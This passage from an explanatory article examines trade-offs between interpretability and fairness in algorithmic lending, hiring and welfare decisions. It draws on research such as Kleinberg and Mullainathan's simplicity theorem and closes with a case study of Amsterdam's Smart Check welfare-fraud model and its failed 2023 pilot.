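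The lending example above doesn't meet the disadvantage condition, because group B makes up its largest share of applicants among the best payers. For a case that the theorem covers, suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and 600 in group A and 400 in group B have steady incomes. Ninety percent of steady earners would repay, compared with 60 percent of everyone else. The lender can make 1,200 loans.

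| How the lender chooses | Repayment rate | Group B's share of loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores income and draws lots | 75% | 50% |
| Takes steady earners first, then draws lots | 85% | 43.3% |
| Takes group B's steady earners first, then draws lots among everyone else | 77.5% | 58.3% |
| Takes everyone in group A first, then draws lots in group B | 77% | 16.7% |

The theorem guarantees that some rule beats drawing lots by both measures, and taking group B's steady earners first does so here. But it favors them over steady earners in group A who are just as likely to repay. A rule that ignores group couldn't beat drawing lots by both measures here, because it could raise the repayment rate only by accepting more steady earners. Only 40 percent of steady earners are in group B, compared with 60 percent of the other applicants, so group B's share would fall. A more accurate model therefore doesn't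 automatically help the disadvantaged group.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan let the improved rule use group membership, and their proof relies on separating people by group. They point out that the groups might differ in something decision-makers already consider, such as where people live. A lender that used race this way would be committing disparate treatment. Kleinberg and Mullainathan have no general result for improvements that ignore group membership. They also describe a case in which every improved rule has to treat some people with the same inputs and the same group differently, for instance by lottery, which would be hard to justify to the person who lost.

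Their other main result explains the last row of the table. A lender that looks at income gains nothing from also knowing an applicant's group, but one that ignores income can make more money by preferring group A, because 78 percent of group A would repay and only 72 percent of group B. Under the same conditions, this incentive appears whenever a rule that ignores group pools people of different value.

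A simple model can create a strong incentive to use a protected trait. Suppose an employer wants people who meet at least two of three criteria, and 90 percent of group A but only 10 percent of group B meet each criterion, independently of the others. The groups are the same size, and the employer hires half of the candidates. If the employer can check only one fact about each person, 91 percent of its hires will be qualified if it checks one of the criteria, and 97 percent if it checks group membership, even though group membership itself has no effect on whether anyone meets the criteria. A ban on using the protected trait therefore matters more when the model is simple.

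Kleinberg and Mullainathan find a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr on American laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, perhaps because employers used race to guess whether applicants had a record. The experiment supports the idea that people use group membership in place of missing information, though it didn't involve interpretable models.

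The theorem doesn't cover equalized odds, because its measure of fairness is group B's share of acceptances, which is close to demographic parity. It also requires more than a lower average in group B. In one of the paper's examples, group A has the higher average overall, but group B has the higher average both among people who have a certain characteristic and among people who don't. In that case, a simple rule based on the characteristic and group can't be improved on both measures at once. The paper also leaves open whether anything similar holds for models that add up weighted inputs, which include the scorecards lenders have used for decades. And "strictly better" can mean better by a tiny amount, so a lender still has to measure how much simplicity worsens both measures on its own data.

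### Corrections that are hard to put into words

A developer who finds a disparity may correct it in a way that makes decisions harder to explain. Separate cutoffs for each group are easy to state, but the law restricts them. Other methods transform the inputs before training so that they reveal less about a person's group. According to Ferry and colleagues, the transformed inputs can lose their original meaning, which makes it impossible to build an understandable model from them. For example, a scorecard with only three inputs would not help an applicant understand a decision if each input combined her income, debts and address.

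Some corrections also rely on chance. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested the tool ThresholdOptimizer across eight evaluations in areas such as lending, health care and criminal justice. The tool gives each group its own cutoffs and decides some cases at random so that the groups' rates match. Identical runs of the software produced different results until Narla fixed the starting point of its random number generator. This made the decisions repeatable, but a borderline applicant who was refused still had no better explanation than chance.

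The size of the original gap partly determines whether the correction is worth the loss of clarity. The correction reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where the groups' selection rates differed by more than 20 percentage points. The other five also improved when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the cutoffs using fresh data. But the correction increased the disparity in three of the four cases where the original gap was below 5 points. A lender already close to parity could therefore make its decisions both harder to explain and less equal by applying the correction.

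### Reasons that leave out the correction

Suppose a lender approves people in group A who score at least 0.70 and people in group B who score at least 0.66. A man in group A scores 0.68, and his rejection letter says that his debts are too high. This is true, because lower debts would have raised his score enough. But someone in group B with the same debts and score would have received the loan, which the letter omits. A complete explanation would include the cutoff and how the lender chose it. That information would also give him evidence for a discrimination claim, so the lender has a strong reason to withhold it.

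Deepak P, Sanil V and Jose (2021), in *On Fairness and Interpretability*, describe a related dilemma. If a company mentions ethnicity when it explains a decision influenced by a fairness correction, the person may feel that the company has ignored her individuality. If it leaves ethnicity out, the explanation may be poor. They propose that companies state in plain language which kind of fairness their system is designed to achieve and how it balances fairness against other goals, then relate each decision to those aims. For example, if the system treats an income of $40,000 as $35,000 to make the groups comparable, the company should explain why.

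They also suggest a fallback for when a fair decision has no reasonable explanation based on the person's own data. The company would admit this and explain only the fairness goal, and it should expect more appeals. This is more honest than inventing a reason, but under American credit rules, a lender that can't state its reasons after a fairness correction needs a different correction.

People can understand an adjustment for a group when it is a public rule. Deepak P and colleagues mention the Indian civil service examination, which allows candidates from disadvantaged groups a higher maximum age and more attempts. Anyone can read those limits and object to them. Corrections that a developer makes during training are the hardest to explain, because they change a model's weights without appearing as an input or a cutoff.

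### Explanations that are less accurate for one group

A lender can send every refused applicant the same kind of letter and still give one group less accurate explanations. Suppose its explanation method correctly describes the model's behavior for 95 percent of refused applicants in group A and 80 percent in group B. If 900 of the 1,000 refused applicants are in group A, the method is accurate for 93.5 percent of them overall. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, even though applicants in group B are four times as likely to get a misleading explanation.

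Two groups of researchers have found gaps in the quality of explanations for different groups of people. Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested methods that explain a complicated model by fitting a simple one to imitate it. On data from finance, health care, college admissions and the American justice system, the simple models matched the complicated ones significantly better for some groups than for others. Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, also compared how stable and how short the explanations were. Ferry and colleagues, who review both papers, report that the gaps often affected minority groups and depended on the model and the explanation method.

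One likely cause is that these methods, like predictive models, minimize an average error that a small group barely affects. Balagopalan and colleagues reduced the gaps in some settings with training techniques that protect against poor results for subgroups, but they still recommended telling users about any gap that remained. A lender that has data on applicants' groups can measure the gap by checking its explanations against the model separately for each group. Any lender can avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to read directly, so in this case the same choice serves both interpretability and fairness.

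Ferry and colleagues cite research showing that counterfactual methods may also recommend changes that take more effort for members of some groups, and other research on equalizing that effort. If refused applicants in group B start further below the cutoff, even accurate advice will include larger changes for them. Understating those changes would mislead them, so the lender would have to change the model or offer help.

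### What explanations give away

An explanation about one person can expose another person's data. Some methods explain a decision by showing real cases from the training data, such as an earlier borrower with similar finances who defaulted. If only a few members of a group have borrowed in a town, a neighbor might recognize the borrower. Someone may also be able to work out from explanations whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Ferry and colleagues report that unusual people and members of minority groups are at higher risk of this, partly because their records are more likely to appear in explanations. A lender can reduce the risk by describing the standard an applicant failed to meet instead of showing her another customer's record.

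Explanations also reveal how a company's model works. The lender in the earlier example told an applicant she needed either $5,000 more income or six more months in her job. A competitor could learn from that one letter that the lender values a year in the job as much as $10,000 of income.

Companies also worry that applicants will use this knowledge to manipulate their scores. The concern is weak if the input directly affects repayment, since an applicant who pays off her debts to get a loan becomes a safer borrower. It is stronger if the input merely correlates with repayment, such as where someone shops, because people can change their habits without becoming safer borrowers. But such inputs may also be proxies for a protected trait, so outsiders have good reason to want them disclosed. When a company claims a trade secret, the Court of Justice requires disclosure to a court or regulator,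 which can then check for proxies without making the model public.

### Measuring the cost of simplicity

Requiring a model to be interpretable rules out some models, so the best interpretable model can't fit the training data better than the best model overall. Ferry and colleagues note that the same is true of a fairness requirement. The loss of fit may be close to zero, however, and a simpler model sometimes predicts better on new cases because it hasn't been fitted to chance patterns in the training data.

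*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) compared models on records from Florida and Kentucky. Several interpretable models, some small enough to fit in a small table, predicted reoffending as well as black boxes did and better than COMPAS.

The trade-off was larger when Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) required both fairness and interpretability in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*. They used mathematical optimization to find the most accurate small tree that kept the gap between groups under a set limit. At the same limit, their trees were about 4.2 percentage points less accurate on new data than the best complex models. But the trees consistently reached almost complete parity, which the other methods rarely did. A lender might reject that loss of accuracy, while a public agency might accept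 it to get a rule that everyone can read.

Searching for such models takes a lot of computing, because the number of possible trees or rule lists grows very quickly with the number of inputs. The fairness requirement can make the search easier. Ferry and colleagues describe a method for rule lists that uses the conflict between accuracy and fairness to discard whole groups of candidates without examining each one.

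Fairness corrections can also have little effect on accuracy in practice. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programs with limited resources in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. They adjusted the selection for each group so that the programs reached similar shares of the people in need, and the loss of accuracy was negligible. The adjustment used group membership, so a lender couldn't simply copy it. But it can be described in one sentence, which suggests that an effective correction doesn't have to be hard to explain.

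FinRegLab's study of lending tested both explanations and ways of reducing disparities. Automated searches for fairer models worked better than the traditional approach of removing or adjusting a few suspicious inputs, for both simple and complex models. This favors searching widely over simply shortening the list of inputs. Ferry and colleagues describe another experiment that varied the number of inputs directly. Its results differed across datasets, depending on how the inputs, the protected trait and the outcome were related.

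An agency may also give up accuracy for interpretability and get little understanding in return. For *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues asked people to predict a model's outputs and identify its most important inputs in two public policy settings. People sometimes understood black boxes with explanations as well as they understood supposedly interpretable models, and extra information could confuse them. A law that requires a particular type of model might therefore achieve less than one that requires companies to test whether people understand the model.

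### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a model that was both readable and fair to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city had reason to be careful, because a national scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefits fraud brought down the government in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes how the project began in 2019. At the time, caseworkers chose which applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped its model, Smart Check, would flag fewer people and find more real problems, and projected savings of €2.4 million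 a year.

The developers used an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate, readable contribution from each input. The 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy," while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the welfare population. The city admitted that the label was partly subjective.

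The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and leave out age. In March 2022 the council called for the project to end, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later credited the council with "valuable input" on the design.

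The city had to choose a definition of fairness. These are the original model's results for Dutch nationals and everyone else, as Lighthouse Reports calculated them from the city's figures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
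| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three measures, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. This share is not the false positive rate. If *p* is the share of a group that deserves investigation, the two are related as follows:

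$$\frac{\text{false positives}}{\text{all applicants}} = (1-p) \times \text{FPR}$$

The table implies that *p* was about 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 14 percent of each group, it would have met the city's standard. But it would have flagged 26 percent of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 35 percent of the non-Dutch ones. The city's definition equalized the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, but an honest applicant would probably care more about her own risk of being wrongly flagged.

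In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

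The developers corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among cases that didn't. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong increased, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The city had not checked results for parents.

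Reweighting kept the model as readable as before, with 15 inputs and a visible contribution from each. But an applicant could not have learned from those contributions that the developers had weighted past cases by nationality. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might treat migrants fairly on average while still disadvantaging migrant women, or migrant women in particular neighborhoods. Nobody could read this from the model either.

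Smart Check then screened nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot. The pilot ran from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. An employee checked each flagged application before a full investigation, and another made the final decision on benefits.

The pilot failed on both of the city's criteria. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a cutoff that was too low, which the city could have raised. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance because there were so few applications. The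 city also couldn't compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications, because the model had replaced their screening during the pilot.

Nobody tested a more complicated model alongside Smart Check, so the pilot can't show whether readability made the results less fair. The developers could read every part of their model but didn't foresee whom it would wrongly flag until they compared groups, first in the test and then in the pilot.

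Outsiders could check the results only because the city cooperated. Data protection law prevented the city from giving the journalists individual records, so they wrote tests for the city to run on its own computers. The journalists received totals for eight demographic characteristics. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Published explanations can also be out of date. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as choosing cases better than staff and treating almost all groups more equally.

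The project's manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. According to Pulitzer Center, the city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to choosing which applications to investigate, although the city's analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city has several times postponed a report it promised on human bias in the welfare process.
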